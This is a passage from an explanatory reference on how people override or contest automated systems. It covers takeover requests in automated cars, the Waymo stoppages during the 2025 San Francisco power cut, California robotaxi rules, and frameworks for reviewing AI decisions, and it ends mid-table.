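The car can also prompt the driver to take control. The United Nations regulation calls this a transition demand, more commonly known as a takeover request. If the system will have to hand over control at a point known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must prompt the driver early enough that it could still stop the car before that point if the driver didn't respond. For unexpected events, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects them.

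The system keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins stopping the car, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The car must switch on its hazard lights and stop in the safest place it can reach, which might be the hard shoulder. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. Engineers call this stable stopped state a minimal risk condition. The car must not move off again until the driver acts, and the driver must restart the vehicle before reactivating the system.

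Here is what could happen at 130 km/h if the driver never responds and the car doesn't slow down in the first 10 seconds:

| Time after the request | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A visual warning appears with a sound or vibration, and films or games on the car's screens stop | 0 m |
| 4 seconds | By now the warning must have become stronger and include a vibration | about 145 m |
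| 10 seconds | The earliest time at which the car may start to stop | about 360 m |
| 19 seconds | The car is stationary, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | about 525 m |

A car heading for an exit at this speed must therefore ask at least 525 metres beforehand, and earlier if it brakes more gently.

### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies, most of them done in driving simulators, of how long drivers need to take over. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres. But the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or doing another visual task, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

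The average takeover time is a poor basis for a time limit, because the limit has to protect slow drivers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in a motorway simulator with no emergency. The typical driver needed about 4.5 seconds after watching the road and about 6 seconds after reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the timeline above, the slowest driver would take over more than 6 seconds after the car had stopped, possibly in a lane of traffic.

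Ten seconds therefore seems enough for most drivers who are awake. Simulator studies may overestimate or underestimate response times. Participants know that they can't get hurt, which could make them slower, but they also expect a takeover request within the hour, which could make them faster. A commuter who hasn't had a request for months may respond much more slowly.

Most of these studies also measure when a driver first brakes, steers or holds the wheel, and a driver can do any of these without understanding the traffic. The regulation partly accounts for this. During a takeover request, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the car can also confirm that the driver is attentive, but a driver who brakes or steers firmly enough can take over without that check.

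The car takes longest to respond when the driver is asleep. The system must check for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and the manufacturer may let it count signs from up to the last 30 seconds. If it does not find them, it must warn the driver and, at most 15 seconds later, issue a takeover request. After the driver fell asleep, the car could therefore drive for 55 seconds, including the 10-second wait, and cover almost 2 kilometres before it began to stop.

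### Emergencies that leave no time for a handover

That delay is acceptable only if the car can handle emergencies by itself. The United Nations regulation requires the system, while active, to handle all situations, including failures, and to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

For example, the regulation specifies when the system must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it. It has to do so if the time left before a collision is more than:

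(difference in speed) ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

Suppose Marta's car is travelling at 130 km/h when another car moves into her lane at 100 km/h. The difference is 8.3 metres a second, so the formula gives just over one second, or a gap of about 9 metres. If the gap is any larger, the system must avoid the collision, provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The average driver in the simulator studies would still have needed more than another second to take over.

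Overriding is useful when Marta notices a problem early, such as smoke on the road ahead, or when she wants to drive. In a case like this one, her safety depends on decisions engineers and regulators made before she bought the car.

### Standards for faults and for hazards without a fault

Two international standards guide that earlier work. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems, such as a steering motor receiving a wrong signal. Engineers list what each fault could do and rate how badly it could injure people (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it would matter (up to 4), and how hard it would be for those involved to avoid harm (up to 3). If the ratings total 10, the maximum, the part needs the strictest safety measures, called level D. A total of 9 means level C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

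The last rating depends partly on whether the driver can override the fault. A fault that turns the wheel slightly at motorway speed could kill people and could happen on any trip. If at least 99 per cent of drivers could correct it because they are holding the wheel, the rating for avoiding harm is 1 and the total is 8, or level B. If drivers may be reading, far fewer could respond in time, so the rating rises to 3 and the part needs level D. ISO 26262 therefore requires engineers to make the system safer when they can't rely on the driver to correct a fault.

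A car can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. A camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, which result from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse by drivers. Developers look for conditions that could cause such a hazard, change the design or restrict where the system may operate, and then test for situations they hadn't thought of. They can never show that they have found every hazardous condition, so they aim to make the remaining risk acceptably small.

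Neither standard specifies how a car should drive, so in theory two cars could meet both and still behave differently when someone cuts in. Regulation No. 157 adds some rules on behaviour that other road users can rely on. The car should move steadily within its lane to avoid confusing them, and its lane changes must be "predictable and manageable". When it changes lanes in ordinary traffic, it should try not to make an approaching vehicle slow down. If it can't avoid this, it must not force the other driver to brake harder than 3 m/s², unless local traffic rules set a more specific limit.

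### Who is driving

A driver who thinks the car is in charge won't be ready to override it. The risk is greatest with level 2 systems, which can feel much like level 3 to the driver. Under UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, such systems support drivers but don't replace them, and only automated driving systems may let the driver disengage. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects to letting drivers take their hands off the wheel in level 2 cars. It argues that people pay less attention as systems improve, yet remain legally responsible for everything the car does.

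On 23 March 2018, a Tesla with its level 2 Autopilot switched on steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a concrete barrier at about 71 miles an hour, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2020 that he hadn't braked or tried to steer away, and that the car had detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. The board concluded that he was probably distracted by a game running on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention was ineffective.

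The driver had told relatives that the car had steered towards the same barrier before. He had good reason to know he might need to override it, yet he behaved as though the car could manage alone. Clearer labels might help drivers who misunderstand a system, but they probably would not have helped him much.

The United Nations regulation deals with this partly through design. A car with automated lane keeping must show, within the driver's peripheral vision, that the system is active. When the system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to a level 2 mode that continues to steer or control speed. It may only provide steering support that gradually decreases while the driver gets used to being in control. A recorder also stores data that investigators can use to work out how the driver and the system interacted.

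### The global rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted broader rules for fully automated vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that governments voted on identical requirements under two treaties. The first has 62 parties, which accept each other's approvals. The second includes the United States, China and Canada, and leaves each country to approve vehicles itself. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the first treaty six months to object. The rules will take effect under that treaty unless more than a fifth of its parties object. A UN official expects them to take effect in January 2027.

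NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, says the rules cover the safety of interactions between users and automated systems. Their treatment of override may soon change. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that in May the expert group behind the rules listed the deactivation of automated systems among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement.

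The approach also differs from that of Regulation No. 157. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the new rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on manufacturers' safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe). If regulators treat handovers this way, a manufacturer might have to show that its own waiting time is safe instead of meeting a fixed minimum of 10 seconds. It could then give a driver who is reading more time than one who is watching the road, but drivers would find it harder to know what to expect from an unfamiliar car.

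Many vehicles under the new rules will have nobody at the wheel. The Korea Herald cites an estimate that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. The person who most needs to override such a car may be outside it, such as a police officer who wants it to pull over or avoid a closed road. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would require automated vehicles to be able to detect and respond to such instructions, whether officers give them by lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. The system may hand over to a user who can drive, if there is one. Otherwise the manufacturer could let the officer drive the car or have its staff intervene remotely, which helps only if the staff respond in time.

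## Waymo in the San Francisco power cut: human checks that came too slowly

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 driverless cars in the city. Many of them stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes with their hazard lights blinking, and some were waiting for a remote worker to respond to a query.

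The cars' software requested these reviews when it could not determine whether to proceed, and nobody had challenged its decisions. The case is still relevant to systems that let people challenge decisions, because reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases an hour, whether software or a person sends them.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes the software first asks a remote worker to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car waits for the answer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker advises the car on the safest action without taking control, and the car then usually drives on. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the state's rules for driverless cars, calls this person a remote assistant,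 as opposed to a remote driver, who steers and brakes the car from a distance.

A driver in the front seat can often take over within seconds, but a robotaxi's passengers can only wait, contact the company or get out. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the power cut, that it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it first deployed its cars. The confirmations had worked in smaller outages.

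### The afternoon and evening of the power cut

The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) wrote one, and San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

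| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12.00 pm | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5.00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a stopped Waymo car |
| 5.43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew |
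| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6.00 to 8.00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car later drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times.

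Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had occurred at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have been made without one. But one stopped car can block a whole street, so traffic can still be held up when most crossings succeed.

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a city transit vehicle was held up for 41 minutes behind a stalled Waymo car. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes it missed many more because its staff were too busy to record them.

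Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching the company. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road.

That should have been easier to prevent than the backlog of requests from cars. The dispatchers made about one call every ten minutes. A few staff assigned only to the hotline could probably have answered most of those calls immediately, unless many other callers were using it.

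### Why the cars waited so long

Experts who spoke to Axios at first suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks, leaving the cars unable to reach remote staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the staff might have sent advice that the cars' software wouldn't accept, or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly.

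Waymo later said that so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind. The company's account fits the timing, since signals had been dark for about five hours before requests surged. But it doesn't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages were an "operational management failure" and that he saw no sign that the cars' software had failed.

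Waymo hasn't disclosed how many remote assistants were working, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 40 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they handle 80 a minute, which is plenty if 60 normally arrive. Then the lights fail, and 120 arrive every minute for half an hour:

requests waiting = (120 − 80) × 30 = 1,200

wait for the last arrival = 1,200 ÷ 80 = 15 minutes

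If arrivals then fall back to 60 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another hour to clear.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 15 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| 90 | 0 | None |

The surge lasts 30 minutes, but cars have to wait for 90. A similar delay may explain why San Francisco received the most reports after Waymo suspended its service, although cars returning to their depots also had to cross dark junctions.

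Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so if each waiting car had only one request open, the real queue must have been shorter than in the example. The length of such a queue is limited only because the cars in it have stopped moving and so don't send new requests.

A small increase in the time each answer takes can keep the backlog growing after the surge ends. If confusing streets raise that time to 45 seconds, the same 40 people can handle only about 53 requests a minute, which is fewer than the normal 60.

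The company could keep up with the surge by having 60 people on duty, but 30 would be enough on a normal day. Staffing for the peak is expensive because the extra 30 people would rarely be needed. The peak is also hard to predict from ordinary demand, since a power cut makes hundreds of cars send similar requests within minutes, whereas Medicare patients appeal against separate denials throughout the year.

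### Which car to answer first

Smith argues that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. In the invented example, suppose 60 of the 1,200 waiting cars are blocking ambulances, fire engines or buses. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, some of those 60 cars could wait 15 minutes. If staff answer those cars first, all 60 get an answer within 45 seconds, and no other car waits more than 45 seconds longer than before.

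Staff also need to know which cars are blocking each other. Pictures from the power cut showed robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. Telling the second car to proceed doesn't help until the first has moved, so Smith doubts that a system that treats each car separately can clear such a jam.

Waymo can put urgent cases first only if it knows which ones they are. A dispatcher can tell it that an ambulance is stuck, but on 20 December the dispatchers were waiting on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026 that it had since created a system for prioritising problems and given its hotline staff more training.

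### Whether stopping in traffic is safe enough

Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. Robotaxis like Waymo's are meant to be level 4, which means that the system must reach this condition by itself when it can't continue. If a car merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. But level 3 requires somebody in the car who can take over, and a robotaxi may be carrying only passengers or nobody.

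He has argued for four years that the industry standard for these levels, SAE J3016, should set a minimum for what counts. California's definition shows why that might be useful. It describes a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue, but it doesn't specify where the car may stop. Read literally, it could include a car standing across a junction. It might also exclude that car if the car is waiting for advice, because it hasn't given up its trip. Either way, the definition covers the risk of a crash but not the delay to a patient in an ambulance behind the car.

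Where a car stops can matter even for the people inside it. In November 2026 a Waymo car stopped on railway tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down. According to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, two passengers fled before the empty car reversed through a barrier. Nobody was hurt.

There is a good argument for stopping when the software's confidence is low. A car that drives into a junction on a wrong guess may kill someone, whereas most stops only delay other people. The argument weakens as more cars stop at once, because each additional stopped car increases the chance of blocking an emergency vehicle.

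### Waymo's remedy and the risk it shifts

Waymo has added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about failed signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. The company can also now mark part of a city as having no power. Cars there can then attribute dark signals to the outage and send fewer requests for confirmation.

In the invented example, if the second change cut the surge from 120 requests a minute to 60, the original 40 people could keep up. Hiring 20 more would also work, but the marker costs much less and would still help if the fleet doubled.

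The risk is that a car will now cross when a person would have told it to wait. Suppose the marker removes 1,000 requests, five of which staff would have rejected. Then 1,000 cars avoid a wait, and five of them cross when they shouldn't. Most of those five might still cross safely, but the danger has moved from people delayed by stopped cars to people in or near the junction.

Whether the checks were worth the delay depends on how often the remote assistants' answers changed what a car did, a figure Waymo has not published. If the assistants almost always confirmed the car's plan, the checks added little except delay. Waymo told the CPUC that, unless an expert examines each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed the help it received.

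The marker also gives a car only part of the information it needs. Waymo says police had to direct traffic at some junctions during the power cut. A car that correctly treats the signal as dark could still be wrong to proceed if an officer is holding up a hand.

### What regulators learned and required

After the power cut, the CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) both said they were looking into it, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Much of the public evidence comes from filings by Waymo and the city, which are the two sides' own accounts, not a regulator's findings.

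Important facts are still missing. At the hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity. The company first claimed that the total number of long stops was confidential, but later disclosed it voluntarily. San Francisco still doesn't have data on where each stop happened or how long it lasted, which it says it needs for disaster planning.

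Under DMV rules adopted in April 2026, a company applying to run driverless cars must describe what triggers a request for remote help and how quickly staff respond. This description will be informative only if it covers emergencies, because a company could report an average response time of ten seconds over a year and still leave cars waiting for 15 minutes on its worst evening.

State legislators considered requiring at least one remote worker for every three cars in an earlier version of SB 1246, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. For 829 cars, that would mean about 276 people. If each took 30 seconds per request, they could have answered simultaneous requests from all 829 cars in about 90 seconds.

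The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets, objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars need help. This is a fair criticism, because a fleet whose cars request help once a week needs far fewer people than one whose cars request it every hour. But the average rate of requests is also misleading when one event can affect the whole fleet. A rule could instead require a company to show that it can handle a stated emergency, such as every car in a district requesting help within ten minutes, and let the company choose whether to hire staff or reduce requests.

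SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the official digest published in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the law requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once. The digest mentions no staffing ratio. If the capacity requirement covers only the connections, a company could comply and still have too few people to answer.

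The law does more for the people who have to deal with a stranded car. Companies previously had no duty to send help to the scene, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). Under the new law, they must send a local technician immediately after a crash or when an official requests one, and tell local authorities where their cars are if a failure affects the whole fleet. They must also report response times every quarter, and cities can sue for civil penalties.

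San Francisco had asked more broadly for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies rehearse with local agencies. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Both requests address the difficulty that a procedure that works for 100 cars may fail for 1,000 of the same cars.

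### How police and fire crews can move a robotaxi

San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Driving the car away is an override, but the firefighter may need the company's cooperation first.

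First responders recorded at least four incidents on 20 December in which they moved stopped Waymo cars, but Waymo knew of only two. Even when an override succeeds, it takes a firefighter away from the fire. Waymo and the city agree that companies rely too much on first responders to remove their cars.

A 2024 law, AB 1777, gave officials stronger powers from July 2026. The table combines those powers with the DMV's rules, as described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

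| What officials can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Call the company | Respond within 30 seconds |
| Send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars | Direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
| Move the car themselves | Provide a manual override and instructions for removing the car from the road |
| Issue a police notice about an alleged traffic violation | Respond within 72 hours |

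The first three help while a car is in the way. The police notice is a challenge after the event and may improve the company's later behaviour.

The 30-second limit would have greatly helped a dispatcher who was on hold for most of an hour. The two-minute limit is weaker than it sounds, because the company only has to instruct its cars within that time. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department reworded its definition to match the law after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law did. The DMV expects cars inside the area to leave, but a car stuck behind three others may not be able to. At 5.32 pm and 5.37 pm on 20 December, the city sent companies messages asking them to avoid the area of a fire. At 5.53 pm, a dispatcher was still on hold about the Waymo car blocking the street.

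Future robotaxis may have no steering wheel, so a firefighter couldn't drive them. For such cars, SB 1246 requires that remote staff be able to switch the car off, move it as an official directs, or put it in neutral so that people can push it. It also extends officials' powers to traffic and parking officers. These powers again depend on a remote worker answering.

Other states have had similar trouble. Texas introduced licensing and required emergency plans after robotaxis blocked first responders there, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports.

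### Later incidents in 2026

Waymo's cars have since made both kinds of mistake in floods, failing to stop and stopping when they should have kept moving. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into floodwater. On 18 November its cars in San Francisco stopped in flooded streets and junctions, and the company paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It isn't clear whether slow answers from remote staff contributed.

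A day earlier, the DMV had barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways, and the company then withdrew them from freeways across the country. One reason was a car's response to a rolling roadblock, in which police weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the car tried to drive past. That week Waymo also recalled its robotaxis over problems at closed freeway lanes and at junctions where people direct traffic by hand, and supplied a software update.

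Hogan doesn't connect the recall with the changes Waymo made after the power cut. But the roadblock shows a limit of any review that begins only when the software is unsure. If the car mistook the police car for an ordinary slow vehicle, it would not have requested help, and having more remote assistants would have made no difference.

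## How designers decide what may be challenged, when and by whom

Reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases, whether they work for Waymo, an insurer or a stock exchange. Designers therefore have to choose which decisions people may challenge and how long everyone else should wait for the result.

### A cost rule

One method is to compare what a review is likely to gain with what it is likely to cost:

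value of a review = *e* × *s* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M* − *c* − *d*

The first part is the expected benefit, where *e* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *s* is the chance that a review corrects a wrong decision, and *L* is the loss if the mistake stands. The second part is the expected harm from a bad review, where *f* is the chance that the reviewer reverses a correct decision and *M* is the resulting loss. Finally, *c* is the cost of the review, and *d* is the harm the delay causes to everyone who relies on the decision.

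Suppose reviewers correct 80 per cent of wrong decisions and reverse 10 per cent of correct ones. Either kind of mistake costs $1,000, a review costs $50, and the delay costs $100. The value of a review is then 900*e* − 250 dollars, so it pays only if the chance of error is above about 28 per cent. That threshold changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | A review pays if the chance of error is above |
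|---|---|
| No change | 28% |
| Nobody has to wait for the review (*d* = 0) | 17% |
| The reviewers are less accurate (*s* = 0.5, *f* = 0.2) | 50% |
| A wrong decision that stands costs $10,000 | 3% |
| Reversing a correct decision costs $10,000 | 64% |

A refusal of urgent medical care is like the case in the fourth row, and a share trade that other firms have already hedged is closer to the one in the last row.

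The chance of error has to be the one for decisions that reach a review. If 5 per cent of all decisions are wrong, reviewing every decision loses $205 each time. Reviewing only the challenged decisions may still pay, because people who challenge a decision are more likely than average to have been wronged. An organisation that knows how accurate its reviewers are can work out this chance from the overturn rate:

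*e* = (overturn rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

With the reviewers in the example, an overturn rate of 45 per cent means that half of the challenged decisions were wrong. The organisation could estimate *s* and *f* by having experts re-examine a sample of reviewed cases using better evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest a way to look for doubtful decisions before anyone complains. Suppose a lender could have chosen any of 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 would refuse a particular applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of picking a wrong one. This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. The figure applies to the choice of model, not to the refusal itself, which may be correct.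 It is therefore a good reason to have someone review her case, but not to reverse the decision automatically.

The rule leaves out some benefits of review. An insurer that expects an outside reviewer to check its denials may decide more carefully. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) add that challenges can reveal systemic errors, so a review that loses money on one case may save more on later ones. A designer can include both effects in the calculation, but they are hard to estimate.

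### Whether a hearing has to pay for itself

A more basic objection is that a person may have a right to be heard even if the drawbacks of a review are likely to outweigh its benefits. Landau and colleagues point out that constitutional due process often requires that individuals be able to challenge government decisions about them. Waldron's argument about dignity leads to the same conclusion, because a person with a view about their own case deserves a chance to explain it, even if they will probably lose.

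*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) gives another reason, citing the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept decisions more readily if they have a voice, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment and an explanation they can understand. A designer could count this acceptance as a further benefit under the cost rule, but Waldron's reason is incompatible with that rule because he would want people to have a hearing even if it made them no more willing to accept the result.

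American law combines the two approaches. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The court weighed the government's interests, including the cost, against the man's interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of more safeguards. It decided that the government could stop the payments, because he could respond in writing before they stopped and have a full hearing afterwards. The court used a calculation much like the cost rule to choose the form and timing of the hearing, but not to decide whether he should have one.

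Designers could do the same by letting everyone send a short written objection to a person with the authority to change the decision, and using the cost rule to decide who gets anything more elaborate. If reading an objection costs $20 and delays nobody, the threshold in the example falls from 28 to 13 per cent. People whose objections fall below even that threshold would still be heard, at a modest cost. This is not possible when a car has to brake within a second, so objections have to be heard when people discuss the rules for braking.

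### Fixed rules or open standards

Whoever creates a right to challenge AI decisions has to decide how much of it to specify. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give individuals such a right in addition to regulating AI systems as a whole. They distinguish contestation rules, which set out the details in advance, from contestation standards, which leave them to later decision-makers. Either may provide only a procedure or also give people substantive rights, meaning specific grounds on which they are entitled to win.

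Kaminski and Urban discuss four existing processes, which fit these categories roughly as follows:

| | Procedure alone | Procedure and substantive rights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Removal of online material under US copyright law | Disputes over credit card bills under the US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Open standard | The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |

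The credit card process is the most predictable for both sides. A cardholder's written report of an error must reach the card company within 60 days of the company sending the bill. The company must acknowledge the report within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The law also lists what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, so cardholders can judge in advance whether they should win.

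Under American copyright law, a website that receives a properly completed complaint must remove the material promptly to keep its protection from liability. The user who posted it can object, and the website then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. The steps and deadlines are public, but nobody has to judge the complaint before the material comes down, so a false complaint can keep it offline for two weeks or more.

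The open standards are harder to plan around. Under the right to be forgotten, a person can ask a search engine operator to remove results about them, for example because the information is out of date. The law recognises certain grounds for these requests, but the operator largely designs its own procedure and weighs each request against the public's interest in the information. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is even less specific, with no detailed steps and no list of grounds on which a refused borrower should win.

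An open standard suits a new kind of system whose typical mistakes nobody knows yet. Once a regulator has seen several thousand disputes, it can list the common grounds for dispute, set deadlines for them, and keep an open category for the rest. If it writes detailed rules too early, it may give people a quick way to dispute things that rarely go wrong.

### Features and practices across a system's life

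*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) sorts recommendations from research published between 2016 and 2021 into five features of a system and six practices for the people who build and run it.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second system, run by someone else, checks each decision, and a person examines any disagreement |
| Interactive control | A clinician corrects a result or adds information the system lacks |
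| Explanations | A refused applicant learns the reasons, and how to contest them |
| Human review | An applicant or their representative asks a person to reconsider |
| Tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can read how developers built the system and how well it performs |

The practices begin before the system exists. Developers assess its possible harms, and the people it will affect argue with them about its data and goals, a process that Alfrink and colleagues call agonistic. Developers test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. They also teach users about its limits and let independent bodies inspect it. A company with a legitimate reason for secrecy can show sensitive details to a trusted inspector without publishing them.

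The framework includes four questions from Lyons and colleagues that designers must answer before release: what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what kind of review applies. The answers depend on each other. If a bank lets applicants contest its debt limit as well as their own data, the reviewer needs authority to change the limit, so a loan officer who can only correct records could not do the review.

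Human review doesn't always improve a decision. Marco Almada, in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), warns that reviewers can introduce new biases. Alfrink and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the results of human and fully automated decisions. They also note that a person at the end of the process may be a poor safeguard if they see only what the system saw. Under the cost rule, extra information makes the reviewer more likely to correct a mistake, and authority determines whether the correction has any effect.

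Alfrink and colleagues report a recommendation to record the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules at the time of each decision. If an applicant appeals six months later, the bank can check whether it applied the old rules correctly, instead of running her data through a newer model that might refuse her for a different reason.

The framework lists things that help people contest decisions, but it doesn't specify how much of each a designer should provide. Some of its suggestions could also make a system less predictable. For example, it suggests using successful challenges as a training signal, which could change a diagnostic model's answers for patients whose cases nobody had disputed. Alfrink and colleagues present the framework as a starting point for testing, so it doesn't establish that systems with these features make better decisions.

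### What people want from a review

Designers can also ask people what kind of review they want. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) observe in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people affected by an algorithm's decision generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. Following that preference can slow reviews, because a person who listens to each applicant takes longer than a computer.

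Lyons and colleagues proposed that people prefer a human reviewer because they want control over the process, to improve their chances of a favourable result, and think a human is easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review.

A human reviewer's openness to influence helps when applicants bring new facts, but it does harm if the reviewer gives way to charm or persistence, because the result then depends on who is asking. A designer could keep most of the benefit by letting people speak to the reviewer and requiring a record of which new fact changed the decision.

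The study also covers only the people a decision is about, and others may want something different. Someone waiting for a liver might prefer a slower, stricter review when another patient asks to move ahead. Preferences are therefore better evidence about how to treat people who challenge decisions than about how often their challenges should succeed.

### A score for contestability

Moreira and colleagues propose measuring how contestable a system is with a Contestability Assessment Score from 0 to 1. An assessor rates eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results:

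score = sum of [weight × (rating ÷ maximum rating)]

Moreira and colleagues illustrate the score with the hospital chest X-ray system from the start of this reference. The system gives a yes-or-no prediction and a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced it. Clinicians can dispute its results but patients can't. The table shows how much each property contributes to the score now, after changes that they consider highly feasible, and after others that they consider moderately feasible.

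| Property | Weight | Now | Highly feasible changes | Moderately feasible changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
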